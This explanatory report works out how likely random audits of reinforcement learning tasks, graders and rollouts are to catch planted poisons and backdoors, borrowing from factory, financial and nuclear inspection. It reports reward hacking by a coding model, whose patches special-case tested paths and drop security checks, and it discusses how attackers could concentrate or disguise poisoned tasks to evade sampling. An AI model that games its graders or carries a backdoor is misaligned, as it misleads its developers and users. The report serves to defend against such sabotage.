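# Random audits of reinforcement learning environments and rollouts, and the chance that they catch a poison

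## What is audited, and what a poison in it looks like

In a random audit of reinforcement learning environments, reviewers examine a random sample of the material a developer uses to train a language model. Developers have far more of this material than their experts can read, and much of it comes from outside firms and open repositories. Most of the problems reviewers find are the result of careless work. The harder task is to catch sabotage, in which someone plants a few harmful items to make the trained model behave as they want.

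### Environments, tasks, graders and rollouts

Language models first learn to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a problem, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) to make whatever led to a high score more likely. Common algorithms compare several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem that every attempt solves or every attempt fails. At this stage the model gets only scores, not worked answers, so it learns the wrong thing when a score is wrong.

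Suppose users of a calendar program report that it rejects 29 February. To turn the report into a training task, a builder puts the program's code from before the repair into a container, an isolated software environment, along with the tools a programmer would need. The builder adds an instruction to fix the reported bug and a set of tests, short pieces of code that run the program on chosen dates and compare the results with the correct ones. The model reads and edits files, runs commands and submits its work. Then the tests run, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.

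An environment is the workspace together with its tasks and its grader. A task is one problem, here the bug report with its instruction. The grader is the means of scoring, here the tests. A rollout is the record of one attempt by the model at a task, including the commands, their results and the final reward. A coding task usually also has a reference solution, here the fix made by the program's maintainers.

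Other environments are replicas of products such as Airbnb, the Bloomberg terminal and Excel, according to Barber and Denain, who surveyed the industry for the research institute Epoch AI. In these, the grader checks an answer or compares a spreadsheet with a reference. Where no single right answer exists, a language model can score the attempt against a rubric. Some people in the industry call one container with one task an environment, and others use the word for a collection of containers with many tasks, so a claim that an auditor checked ten environments could mean ten tasks or many more.

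In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) list 147 environments with 2,201,439 tasks for a model they trained at the company General Reasoning. The 48 software environments hold about 1,900 tasks each on average, while 22 science and education environments hold 85 percent of all the tasks. The training run used only 30,509 distinct tasks, or 1.4 percent. Even at an hour a task, one expert would need about seventeen working years to read those. An automatic curriculum also chose many of them during the run, so nobody could have given the expert the full list beforehand.

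### Who makes environments

Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but reinforcement learning has no comparable stock of problems with reliable scoring. Developers or their suppliers have to build most tasks from scratch, which takes a great deal of labour, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*.

Barber and Denain heard from 18 people at environment startups and at large and newer AI developers, nine in calls and nine in writing. Specialised startups build only environments. Older data firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. They can staff a project faster than a developer could hire because, as one founder said, "they have the guys". Developers also build environments in-house, partly to save the supplier's margin and partly to keep their training priorities secret, and one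 founder had seen much more of this lately. Software companies may help to build environments around their own products, though Barber and Denain infer this from announced partnerships and do not know the terms. The interviews include no market shares, so it is unclear how much of a typical developer's training set comes from outside suppliers.

Environments also come from open releases. Zarov and colleagues built most of their environments themselves. They took others from public collections and added many of those environments during training.

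Several companies and contractors can work on a task before a developer sees it. A November 2026 ChinaTalk report on the trade describes a vendor that sells a clone of PowerPoint with a rubric for good slides. The vendor builds the clone and hires consultants and designers to write the rubric. For coding environments, vendors buy private code repositories from companies, including the bugs and the engineers' fixes. A researcher at one of the newer developers told Barber and Denain that it is hard to know whether contractors have verified their work or have just used a language model to do it.

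Vendors often sell the same product to more than one developer, since each further sale costs them almost nothing. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese developers have bought exactly the products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought, to get material of known quality. It counts dozens of vendors and names at least nine American ones that sell to Chinese developers. Lawfare, citing recent reporting, says the six top Chinese developers together spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies, for all kinds of training data. A developer can demand exclusivity, but it costs four to five times the ordinary price, which is $200 to $2,000 for most tasks. Without exclusivity, a harmful task in a popular product could reach several models at once, and each buyer would have to find it alone unless the buyers share what they find.

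### Poisons, backdoors and natural defects

A poison is a deliberate change to a task, grader or environment, made so that training instils behaviour the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the broader term poisoning attack for any adversary's interference with a model during its training, and data poisoning for cases where the adversary controls part of the training data. The second term fits purchased environments well. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mention outside contractors as a possible way in for an attacker when developers collect data for fine-tuning (the further training that follows pretraining), but note that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of this route less than that of tampering with the public web.

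Some poisons instil a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase in the user's message. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary evaluation can miss the backdoor, as Souly and colleagues point out. A poison with no trigger changes the model's behaviour in general, so tests of the finished model have at least some chance of detecting it. Backdoors are therefore the strongest reason to audit the training material itself, because an auditor who reads a poisoned task may notice something wrong with it even without knowing the trigger.

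Poisons can be small. Souly and colleagues backdoored models with 250 documents in the pretraining data, at every dataset size they tried. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) implanted a backdoor through reinforcement learning by poisoning less than 2 percent of the training tasks. They left the grader unchanged, so an audit of the grader code alone would have missed the poison.

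A natural defect is a flaw in a task or grader that nobody intended. In the calendar example, the tests might try only 29 February 2024. A patch that makes an exception for that one date would pass, earn the reward, and leave the program broken in 2028. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found real cases in the rollouts used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Each rollout had been kept because its patch passed the task's tests. One patch made an exception for the exact path that the test checks. Another left part of a login service without its checks for an encrypted connection and for the signature method. Rajan ran the patches and the reference solutions to confirm that they behave differently. Language models then judged which differences made a patch wrong. No person labelled any case, so the individual verdicts deserve some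 caution.

The login patch looks like something an attacker would want a model to learn. A reviewer of that task would find tests that reward a missing security check, but could not tell from the files whether the tests were careless or deliberate. A poison differs from a natural defect in being deliberate, and the files rarely record intent.

Whether a flaw is a natural defect or a poison affects the odds that an audit catches it. Natural defects are common. Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness against reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task, as the most important mark of quality, and Zarov and colleagues had trouble with nearly all the open environments they used. These defects occur wherever builders make mistakes, and training tends to expose them, because the model finds the loophole and its scores start to look odd. An attacker, however,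 chooses where to put a poison. It may be in only a handful of tasks, and it need not disturb the scores. Guo and colleagues saw almost no effect from their poison on the standard measures of training. An audit that finds many natural defects may therefore still be poor at detecting poisons.

### What an auditor can examine

Before any training, an auditor can read the task text, the grader's code and the reference solution. The most useful check is usually whether the three agree. They often disagree for innocent reasons. Rajan found 15 cases in which the trained model's patch followed the written bug report more closely than the reference solution did, and judged these harmless to the model, though they are defects in the task. When a task is graded with a rubric, the auditor can read the criteria but has to guess how the scoring model will apply them to an unusual answer.

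A reference solution allows a firmer test than reading. Rajan ran a patch and the reference on the same inputs and compared the results, which shows whether they differ, so the auditor only has to judge whether the difference matters. Some task sets lack a reference. For example, Zarov and colleagues report that 982 tasks in the open collection TMax-15K arrived without the programs they needed. The reference must also be trustworthy, because agreement among the task, the tests and the reference solution proves little if a hostile supplier wrote all three.

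Rollouts show what a grader rewarded in practice. During their run, Zarov and colleagues reviewed the rollouts every one to three days. They searched for warning signs, such as a large cluster of attempts with exactly the same score. They also rebuilt the submitted work from the three best attempts in each environment and checked what it did. A rollout exists only once a model has attempted the task, so in a live training run the model may have learned from it before anyone reads it. A developer can avoid this by letting a model attempt new tasks without training on the results, but this takes computing time. Developers also reuse successful rollouts as examples for the model to imitate, so a wrong reward can affect training a second time.

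Some flaws are elsewhere in the workspace. In part of the open MiMo coding set, Zarov and colleagues found the finished solution on another branch of the code repository inside the container. An audit of only the task text and the grader would have missed it.

### The random spot check

In a random spot check, reviewers read a random selection of items and leave the rest unread. The method comes from quality control. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War. Inspectors couldn't test-fire every bullet and still have some to ship, but without any testing, duds would reach the battlefield. So they tested a random sample from each lot and accepted or rejected the whole lot based on the result. Sampling is also useful when full inspection costs too much or takes too long, and both are true for large sets of environments.

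Reviewers who choose tasks by eye will choose the ones that look strange, and a careful attacker will make a poisoned task look ordinary. Random selection gives every item a known chance of review however it looks, which makes it possible to calculate the chance of catching a bad one. Bullets are easier to audit than training tasks, though, because a test firing shows whether a bullet works, while a reviewer can examine a poisoned task and still pass it. Also, nobody at the factory was trying to get duds past the inspectors.

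The detection probability, p, is the probability that reviewers recognise at least one poisoned item during the audit. It depends on the poison count, the sampling fraction and reviewer sensitivity. The poison count, k, is the number of poisoned items in the set under audit. The sampling fraction, f, is the share of all items drawn for review. Reviewer sensitivity, s, is the probability that a reviewer who examines a poisoned item recognises it. Developers can raise f by paying for more review, and perhaps s by paying for better reviewers. The attacker chooses k, within limits, and how to spread the poisoned items across environments and tasks.

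An auditor has to decide how many reviews to pay for, given how likely they are to catch a particular attacker. The attacker might be someone who slips a few tasks into an open repository, or a contractor inside a data firm. A supplier that controls whole environments, including the graders, is harder to catch than either, because it may also learn over repeated deliveries how its customer draws the sample.

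## The arithmetic of random sampling

Before anyone reads a task, an auditor can calculate the chance that a random audit will catch a poison. The calculation needs the number of items in the set (N), the number that reviewers will read (n), the number that are poisoned (k) and reviewer sensitivity (s), which is the chance that a reviewer who reads a poisoned item will notice the poison. The auditor knows N and chooses n, but has to guess k and has to estimate s from experiments in which reviewers look for planted defects.

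### The chance of drawing a poisoned task

Suppose two tasks in a set of ten carry a poison, and reviewers read three tasks at random. Suppose also, for now, that they recognise every poison they read. There are 120 equally likely ways to choose three tasks from ten, and 56 of them use only the eight clean tasks. The audit therefore misses both poisons with probability 56/120, or 47 percent, and the detection probability, p, is 53 percent.

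The same count works for a set of any size. If C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b items from a, then

p = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

This is the hypergeometric formula, which applies when nobody reads the same item twice. It is exact but awkward to solve for n, which an auditor usually wants to know.

A simpler version comes from following the poisoned tasks instead of the reviewers. In the set of ten, reviewers leave seven tasks unread, so the first poisoned task escapes with probability 7/10. If it does escape, six unread places remain among the other nine tasks, and the second poisoned task escapes with probability 6/9. Multiplying the two gives 47 percent again. In a large set the second fraction is almost the same as the first, and so is every one after it until k gets very large. An auditor can therefore treat each poisoned task as escaping with the same probability,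 1 − f, where f is the sampling fraction n/N:

p = 1 − (1 − f)^k

For the ten tasks this gives 51 percent, against the true 53. The short formula always underestimates the chance when there is more than one poison, so an auditor who relies on it reads slightly more than necessary. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr compared the approximation that nuclear inspectors use with the exact formula, and found that the exact formula never saved more than three samples in any case that matters for those inspections.

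The chance of catching a poison depends strongly on the exponent k, the number of poisoned tasks. If reviewers read 1,000 tasks out of 100,000, they have an 87 percent chance of drawing at least one of 200 poisoned tasks. With ten poisoned tasks the chance drops to just under 10 percent, and with one it is 1 percent.

### Reviewers who miss what they read

An audit catches a given poisoned task only if the sample includes it, with probability f, and the reviewer then recognises it, with probability s. Each poisoned task therefore escapes with probability 1 − fs, and

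p = 1 − (1 − f s)^k

*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact version of this calculation. It works out the chance that inspectors miss every bad item in the sample for each possible number of bad items, then averages those chances, weighting each by the hypergeometric probability of drawing that number. For 100,000 tasks, the difference between the exact result and the approximation is negligible.

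Because f and s enter only as a product, doubling the reviewers' sensitivity raises the detection probability as much as doubling the number of tasks they read. But f can't go above 1. Suppose ten tasks in 100,000 carry a poison and reviewers recognise a poison one time in four. If they read all 100,000 tasks, the detection probability is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94 percent. To reach 95 percent, the developer would need better reviewers or more than one reader per task. If only one task is poisoned, the same reviewers have a 25 percent chance of finding it when they read every task.

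Other fields have terms for this problem. Australia's audit standard-setter, the AUASB, uses "non-sampling risk" for the chance that an auditor reaches a wrong conclusion for reasons unrelated to the sample. The international standard for inspecting plant shipments, the IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), lists "efficacy of detection" among the quantities an inspector should determine before choosing a sample size.

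The formula also assumes that the reviewer's chances of catching each poisoned task are independent. An attacker who writes ten poisoned tasks may disguise them all in the same way, and a reviewer who misses one will then probably miss the rest. If the misses are perfectly correlated, full review in the example above detects the attack with probability 25 percent, not 94 percent. The extent to which reviewers miss the same tasks has to be measured by experiment, which a later section discusses.

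### How many reviews a target requires

To find the sample size for a chosen detection probability, set (1 − f s)^k equal to 1 − p, take the k-th root of both sides, and replace f with n/N. This gives

n = (N / s) × (1 − (1 − p)^(1/k))

If the required number of reviews is larger than N, reading every task once is not enough to reach the target. The table gives the number of reviews needed for a 95 percent chance of detection in a set of 100,000 tasks. The last two columns assume that misses are independent.

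| Poisoned tasks in 100,000 | Reviews needed if reviewers miss nothing | If they recognise half | If they recognise a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 1,485 | about 2,970 | about 5,950 |
| 100 | about 2,950 | about 5,900 | about 11,800 |
| 50 | about 5,800 | about 11,600 | about 23,300 |
| 10 | about 25,900 | about 51,800 | impossible (94% at full review) |
| 1 | 95,000 | impossible (50% at full review) | impossible (25% at full review) |

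At an hour a task, 1,485 reviews would take one expert most of a working year, and 25,900 would take about fourteen years. A developer could plausibly pay for an audit that detects a poison of 200 tasks, but very few would pay for one that reliably detects a poison of ten. An audit that covers 95 of every 100 tasks is no longer a spot check.

For small samples, auditors can estimate the number of reviews needed for 95 percent detection as roughly 3N/(ks). The 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20, which appears because a 95 percent target leaves a one-in-20 chance of a miss. With 200 poisoned tasks and perfect reviewers, the formula gives 1,500 reviews, close to the 1,485 in the table. Lowering the target to 90 percent reduces the number only to about 1,140, and raising it to 99 percent increases it to about 2,270.

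The number of reviews an auditor needs depends on whether the attacker must poison a fixed share of the tasks or only a fixed number. If it is a fixed share, the size of the set hardly matters. At 1 percent, about 300 reviews give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one poisoned task, whether the set has 100,000 tasks or two million. If it is a fixed number, the reviews needed grow in proportion to the set. With 200 poisoned tasks among the 2.2 million that Zarov and colleagues list for Avalon-M1, an auditor would need about 32,700 reviews for the same chance, 22 times as many as in a set of 100,000. Attacks needed a fixed number in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. The evidence for reinforcement learning comes later in the report.

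### What a clean sample rules out

Most audits will find no poison, and the developer then has to decide how reassuring that is. Suppose reviewers read 300 tasks chosen at random and find no poison. If a share r of all the tasks were poisoned and reviewers missed nothing, the chance of this result would be about (1 − r)^300, which is 5 percent when r is about 1 percent. At higher rates the chance is below 5 percent, so the auditor can reject those rates with 95 percent confidence.

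If n random draws are all clean, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate of poisoned items is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound comes from solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05 for the rate r. When r is small, the natural logarithm of the left side is about −nr, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Under this rule, 300 clean reviews exclude only attacks that poison more than about 1 percent of tasks. In a set of 100,000, that is 1,000 poisoned tasks, five times as many as in the top row of the table. If reviewers recognise only a quarter of the poisons they read, the limit becomes 3/(ns), or 4 percent, and 300 clean reviews are compatible with 4,000 poisoned tasks.

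The 95 percent is how often the procedure would raise an alarm if the rate really were 1 percent. It doesn't mean that the set has a 95 percent chance of being safe, which depends on how likely an attack was in the first place, and no sample of 300 can settle that. Plant-health inspectors face the same limit when they search shipments for pests. According to guidance from NAPPO, the North American plant-protection body, sampling can never prove that a pest is absent, only that it is rarer than some level. Inspectors commonly ask for 99 percent confidence for plants meant for planting and 80 to 95 percent for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. A developer could likewise ask for more confidence where a poison could do more damage.

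Financial auditors apply the same rule in reverse when they look for fraud. AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* describes a method for cases where the auditor expects errors to be very rare and wants to know whether there is at least one. The auditor chooses a confidence level and the lowest error rate that would be unacceptable, then calculates the sample size from these and the population size. If the sample has no errors, the auditor concludes that the true rate is below the unacceptable one.

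Discovery sampling works well for finding a poison if the auditor sets the unacceptable rate low enough. An accountant looking for false invoices might choose 1 percent, but for ten poisoned tasks in 100,000 the rate is 0.01 percent, and the sample grows to a quarter of the set. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American audit regulator's standard on sampling, also allows non-statistical samples, but the formulas above don't apply to those.

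### Acceptable quality in a factory

Many practical sampling methods come from factories, and a developer that wants to audit suppliers can use existing standards. These standards serve a different purpose from the accountant's sampling. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, who worked on inspection for the Bell telephone system, set out the factory approach in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929). They wanted to use as little inspection as possible to stop poor lots from reaching the buyer. A lot is a batch of similar items that a producer offers together.

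The inspector draws n items, counts the defective ones and accepts the lot if there are no more than c of them, where c is the acceptance number. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, worked through an example with a lot of 1,000 pieces in which the buyer can tolerate at most 3 percent defective. They set the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a lot that bad, at 10 percent. An inspector can meet this condition with a sample of 75 pieces and an acceptance number of zero, 170 pieces and two, or 325 pieces and six.

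Inspecting 75 pieces and allowing no defects gives the same protection as inspecting 170 and allowing two, but it fails more good lots. In the example, the factory's normal production is 0.45 percent defective, which is acceptable. The 75-piece plan would still fail 29 percent of these normal lots, and under Dodge and Romig's procedure someone must then inspect every remaining piece in a failed lot, so the average comes to 340 pieces inspected per lot. The 170-piece plan cuts the failures to about 4 percent and the average to 205 pieces, the lowest of all the combinations.

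Inspectors describe such a plan with its operating characteristic curve. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines this curve as a graph of the chance of accepting a lot against the percentage of defective items in it. Under the plan with 170 pieces, the chance of acceptance is 96 percent when 0.45 percent of the lot is defective, roughly 76 percent when 1 percent is, and 10 percent when 3 percent is.

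Two points on the curve define most plans. The acceptable quality level, or AQL, is the defect rate that the buyer treats as satisfactory, and the plan should nearly always accept lots that meet it. The limiting level, which NIST calls the lot tolerance percent defective, is a defect rate so high that the plan should rarely accept a lot that has it. According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, inspectors customarily reject one lot in 20 at the acceptable level and accept one in ten at the limiting level.

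### Careless producers and poisoners

These plans work well against carelessness. Careless staff will make mistakes in most of a supplier's deliveries, at a fairly steady rate, and inspectors can detect a change in that rate with modest samples. The supplier also wants its lots to pass, and the current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), openly relies on this. A rejected lot costs the producer money, and the standard's stated purpose is to use this economic and psychological pressure to make producers keep their average quality at least as good as the AQL. The standard also limits the buyer's risk of accepting "the occasional poor lot".

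A poisoner needs only one poor lot. An attacker inside a good supplier can leave its average quality unchanged and even benefit from that average. The 2026 edition of the ISO standard also adds skip-lot procedures, under which inspectors leave some lots unexamined. This saves money at little risk when the producer is careful and has a good record, but inspection cannot detect a poison in a skipped lot. A later section covers contracts, which partly determine how a good record should affect later inspection.

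A more basic difficulty is that poisoned tasks can be rarer than the defects a sampling plan is designed to accept. Two hundred poisoned tasks in 100,000 are 0.2 percent of the set, less than half the defect rate of the normal telephone parts that the plan in Dodge and Romig's example aims to accept. An auditor who read 170 tasks and allowed two bad ones would reject the set about one time in 200. If the auditor allowed none, the chance of catching the attack would rise to only 29 percent. With ten poisoned tasks in the set, the audit that allows two would almost never reject it, because the sample of 170 would have to include at least three of the ten.

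An auditor looking for sabotage should use a zero-acceptance plan, in which one confirmed poison is enough to reject the delivery. Two defective telephone parts in a sample of 170 are weak evidence about the rest of the lot, but two deliberate poisons in 170 tasks are very strong evidence that someone is attacking the developer. The two-stage plans of ISO (2022) partly follow the zero-acceptance rule. An auditor accepts a set after the first sample only if that sample has no nonconforming items, but can still accept the set after a second sample if the first had a few.

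Natural defects are so common that rejecting every delivery with a defect would mean rejecting nearly everything. If one task in ten has a natural defect, a made-up but plausible rate, a random sample of 30 tasks will have none only about 4 percent of the time. So the developer needs two rules for the same sample, one that tolerates natural defects up to a set rate and one that tolerates no poisons. The reviewer then has to decide whether each flaw is a natural defect or a poison.

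A mistake at that point can leave most of the poison in place. Suppose reviewers read 1,485 tasks from a set of 100,000, of which 200 are poisoned. On average they will read about three of the poisoned tasks. If they take all three for sloppy work, repair them and move on, 197 remain. In Dodge and Romig's scheme, a failed sample leads the inspector to check the whole lot and correct everything wrong in it, so detection protects the buyer even if the inspector never asks why the parts were bad. A developer can't practically read 100,000 tasks after every suspicious one. It can hold back the delivery or look harder at everything from the same contributor, but it will do so only if the reviewer has flagged the flaw as possible sabotage.

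Dodge and Romig stated that they assumed inspection never overlooks a defect (s = 1 in the notation used here). They also warned that sampling may be the wrong tool for characteristics of vital importance when it is feasible to check every piece. Inexpensive automatic checks on every training task are often feasible, even though expert review of every task isn't.

### Starting from what the attacker needs

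Nuclear inspectors have used the same mathematics to detect deliberate cheating for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. An operator declares what it holds, perhaps several thousand containers of uranium, and inspectors measure a random sample to see whether the contents match. An operator diverting material would overstate what is left in the containers.

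Instead of choosing a tolerable rate of false declarations, the inspectors start from the amount of material that a diverter would want, M. If the average container holds x, anyone who takes the amount M by emptying containers has to empty M/x of them. IAEA (1982) gives its inspectors this formula in the *Safeguards Technical Manual*:

n = N × (1 − β^(x/M))

Here β is the chance of missing the theft, or 1 − p. The number of emptied containers, M/x, corresponds to k, so this is the sample-size formula above with perfect sensitivity. In the manual's example, a plant has 12,000 items of 20 kilograms of uranium each, and the goal amount is 1,500 kilograms, so a diverter would have to empty 75 items. Inspectors need to check 470 items for a 5 percent chance of missing the theft. The acceptance number is zero, which keeps the sample as small as possible.

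In the manual's example, a diverter does no better by taking a little from several kinds of material. The example has seven groups of items, each with a sample large enough to catch a theft of the full 1,500 kilograms from that group alone. The manual splits the theft across the groups in three different ways. The chance of a miss within any single group is often large, but the chance of missing the theft in every group is 4.4, 4.9 and 4.3 percent for the three splits, below the planned 5 percent. The chances of a miss multiply across groups, and taking less from one group makes detection less likely there but more likely in another group, where the diverter must take more.

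That result depends on inspectors always recognising a falsified item. Bevill and colleagues consider a diverter who takes a small amount from each of many containers. Each theft is then harder to measure, but the sample is more likely to include one of those containers. The detection probability can rise and fall as the number of containers changes, so the inspectors calculate it for a range of numbers and plan for the lowest probability. That minimum can be lower still when there are several kinds of material. In the paper's enrichment plant example, which uses invented but realistic figures and small samples, the detection probability is only 11.2 percent when the diverter splits the theft between depleted and enriched uranium.

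Similarly, an attacker may be able to use more poisoned tasks with a subtler flaw in each. Suppose an auditor reads 5 percent of a large set. If the set contains 20 poisoned tasks that a reviewer recognises half the time, the auditor has a 40 percent chance of catching at least one. With 60 tasks that a reviewer recognises one time in ten, the chance is only 26 percent. An auditor who plans around a single pair of values for k and s may overestimate p, because the attacker may choose a pair that is harder to catch. It is safer to work out p for several plausible pairs and take the lowest.

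M is the weak point in applying the formula to poisons. A bomb takes a certain amount of material, so inspectors can set a minimum for the number of items a diverter must tamper with. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) uses a similar minimum in its proposal for detecting very large AI training runs that breach an agreement. Inspectors sample enough computer chips to have a 90 percent chance of finding a trace of a forbidden run. Large runs leave traces on many chips, so a modest sample is enough, while small runs would need far more inspections. A poison has no comparable physical minimum, and a small one can still do harm. The auditor has to take k from experiments on particular models and kinds of attack, and a cleverer attack could lower it.

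Sampling also covers only what is on the list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how an earlier system of nuclear inspections, which concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and how Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system so that inspectors could also look for undeclared sites. No sample from the declared containers, however large, would have found an undeclared plant. Similarly, an audit of training environments cannot select a file outside the folders that reviewers open, or a task that a supplier adds after the draw. The N in these formulas has to count everything that can affect what the model learns. Otherwise, the detection probability applies only to the part of the set that the supplier listed.

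## Whether to sample suppliers, environments, tasks or rollouts

The formulas for random sampling work for any kind of item, so an auditor first has to choose the sampling unit, which is the kind of item to draw at random. This choice affects the chance of drawing the poison and determines what evidence the reviewer has to judge it by. Suppose an attacker tampers with one grader that scores 200 of the 100,000 tasks in a training set. The auditor then has one poisoned item to find when sampling graders, 200 when sampling tasks, and perhaps thousands when sampling rollouts once training has produced them.

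### What a reviewer sees at each level

An auditor who samples suppliers picks a few firms at random and examines everything they do. This can reveal facts that may not be in the task files, such as who wrote a task and who can still edit it. But if one of ten suppliers is hostile and the auditor examines two, the chance of examining the hostile one is only 20 percent, however thorough the audit.

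When the sampling unit is an environment, the reviewer can use the software inside it, read the grader and compare the tasks. A flaw in a shared grader can affect hundreds of tasks, and a reviewer can find it by reading one piece of code. A wrong answer stored with a single task is easier to miss, because the error isn't in the shared code.

A reviewer who samples a task can check its instruction against its tests and reference solution, but can't tell from these files which shortcuts a model will find. The reviewer needs a rollout to see those, and even a rollout doesn't show what else the grader would have accepted.

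Plant inspectors also have to choose a sampling unit, and the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) advises them to consider how far the pest moves. The unit might be a single plant if the pest stays put, or the whole carton if it moves around. By the same reasoning, the environment is a suitable unit for a flaw in shared code, which affects every task in it, and the task is a suitable unit for a wrong answer that affects nothing else.

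Environments also differ greatly in how many tasks they contain. According to Barber and Denain, a replica of a product such as Excel might support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often contains just one, because setting up a code repository is fairly cheap. Where each task has its own workspace and tests, sampling environments is the same as sampling tasks. The relevant groups are then larger, such as all the tasks built from one repository or by one contractor.

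### Whole environments or a few tasks from each

In cluster sampling, an auditor picks whole groups at random and examines the items inside them, as when a fruit inspector opens a few boxes and checks every fruit. In stratified sampling, the auditor takes some items from every group, or stratum. The IPPC describes cluster sampling as often the most practical statistical method and says it works well when inspectors expect pests to be randomly distributed, but an attacker has no reason to distribute poison randomly.

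Consider 500 environments with 200 tasks each, 100,000 tasks in all, of which 200 carry a poison. The scale is realistic for replicas of websites and office software. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of replica websites to train its ChatGPT Agent and reuses them for later models. The table gives the chance of drawing at least one poisoned task under three audits of nearly equal size. The example assumes for now that reviewers recognise every poison they read.

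| Where the 200 poisoned tasks are | 7 whole environments (1,400 reviews) | 1,500 tasks from the whole pool | 3 tasks from every environment (1,500 reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one environment | 1.4% | 95% | 100% |
| 50 in each of 4 environments | 5.5% | 95% | 97% |
| 10 in each of 20 environments | 25% | 95% | 95% |
| One in each of 200 environments | 97% | 95% | 95% |

An auditor who reads seven whole environments out of 500 is very likely to catch a poison spread across 200 of them, but very unlikely to catch one confined to a single environment. If all 200 poisoned tasks are in one environment, the auditor can find them only by opening that environment, and would have to open 475 of the 500 for a 95 percent chance of finding them.

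Reading three tasks from every environment is certain to catch the concentrated poison, because every task in the bad environment is poisoned. When the poison is spread across 200 environments, each poisoned task has a 3 in 200 chance of being read, and the audit reads at least one of them 95 percent of the time. A random draw from the whole pool does equally well against the spread poison. It does slightly worse against the concentrated poison because it takes an average of three tasks per environment, and about one time in 20 it takes none from the bad one.

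Reading the same fraction f of every environment detects the poison with probability at least 1 − (1 − f)^k, the short formula, however the attacker arranges the k poisoned tasks. The formula is exact in the worst case, when no environment contains more than one poisoned task. The probability is higher when an environment contains several, for the same reason as in the earlier set of ten tasks.

Detection is certain in the table only if reviewers recognise every poisoned task they read. If they recognise half, and their misses are independent, reviewing three tasks from the bad environment gives an 87.5 percent chance of detection, and the chance of catching the widely spread poison falls to 78 percent. If the attacker disguised every task in the same way, the chance for the bad environment could be as low as 50 percent.

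Stratifying also barely improves the chance of catching a small poison. If one environment contains 20 poisoned tasks, reading three tasks from each environment has a 27 percent chance of catching at least one, compared with 26 percent for drawing the same number from the whole pool. Stratifying ensures that the sample covers every environment, but the audit still reads only 1.5 percent of the tasks.

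The main argument for reading whole environments is that reviewers have to learn how each workspace works before they can judge its tasks. Reading three tasks from each of 500 environments means learning 500 workspaces. An auditor could compromise by opening 50 environments at random and reading 30 tasks in each, which is also 1,500 reviews. That still catches the widely spread poison about 95 percent of the time, but it catches the concentrated one only 10 percent of the time. The chance of catching a poison that sits in one environment can't exceed the share of environments the auditor opens. An auditor worried about a hostile builder of whole environments should therefore open every environment, even if that means reading fewer tasks in each.

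In financial auditing, too, a block of neighbouring items is rarely an appropriate sample for drawing conclusions about the whole population, according to IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish regulator's version of an international standard. Neighbouring items tend to resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere.

The same standard warns that in systematic selection, where auditors take items at regular intervals, the interval must not match a pattern in the list. In the example above, an auditor who takes every 200th task from a list sorted by environment will read the task in the same position each time. If builders put their easiest tasks at the top, the sample might contain only easy tasks. A fresh random draw inside each environment avoids this.

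### What to use as strata

Auditors can stratify by environment or by anything else that one person could control, because an attacker can concentrate a poison there. IPPC tells inspectors to form a lot from goods that match in characteristics such as origin, grower and packing facility, and warns that they may be unable to draw statistical conclusions if they lump different commodities together for convenience. For training tasks, the nearest equivalents are the supplier, the contractor who wrote the task, and the template or code library it uses. An auditor can stratify by contractor only if the supplier discloses who wrote each task.

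A clean result supports a conclusion only about the stratum it came from. In IAASA's example, 20 percent of the items in an account make up 90 percent of its value. An auditor who samples those large items can draw a conclusion about that 90 percent, but needs other evidence for the rest unless it is too small to matter. Likewise, a developer that samples heavily from a new supplier learns nothing about the old ones from that sample.

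Strata also help after a reviewer finds a problem. When errors in a sample share a feature, such as a location or time period, IAASA suggests that auditors may identify every item with that feature and check them all. It notes that such errors may be intentional. Auditors can dismiss an error as a one-off only in extremely rare cases, and only after extra work to confirm it. For a poisoned task, the shared feature might be the grader or the contractor, which would leave the developer with far fewer tasks to read than the whole set.

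### One grader behind many tasks

If the poison is in a grader, an auditor can often find it with fewer reviews by checking graders instead of tasks. In the example, the 500 environments have 500 graders. One poisoned grader in 500 is the same share as 200 poisoned tasks in 100,000, 0.2 percent. Drawing tasks from the whole pool takes about 1,485 reviews for a 95 percent chance of catching the poison, and many of those reviewers would reread a grader that a colleague had already read. Reading every grader once takes 500 reviews.

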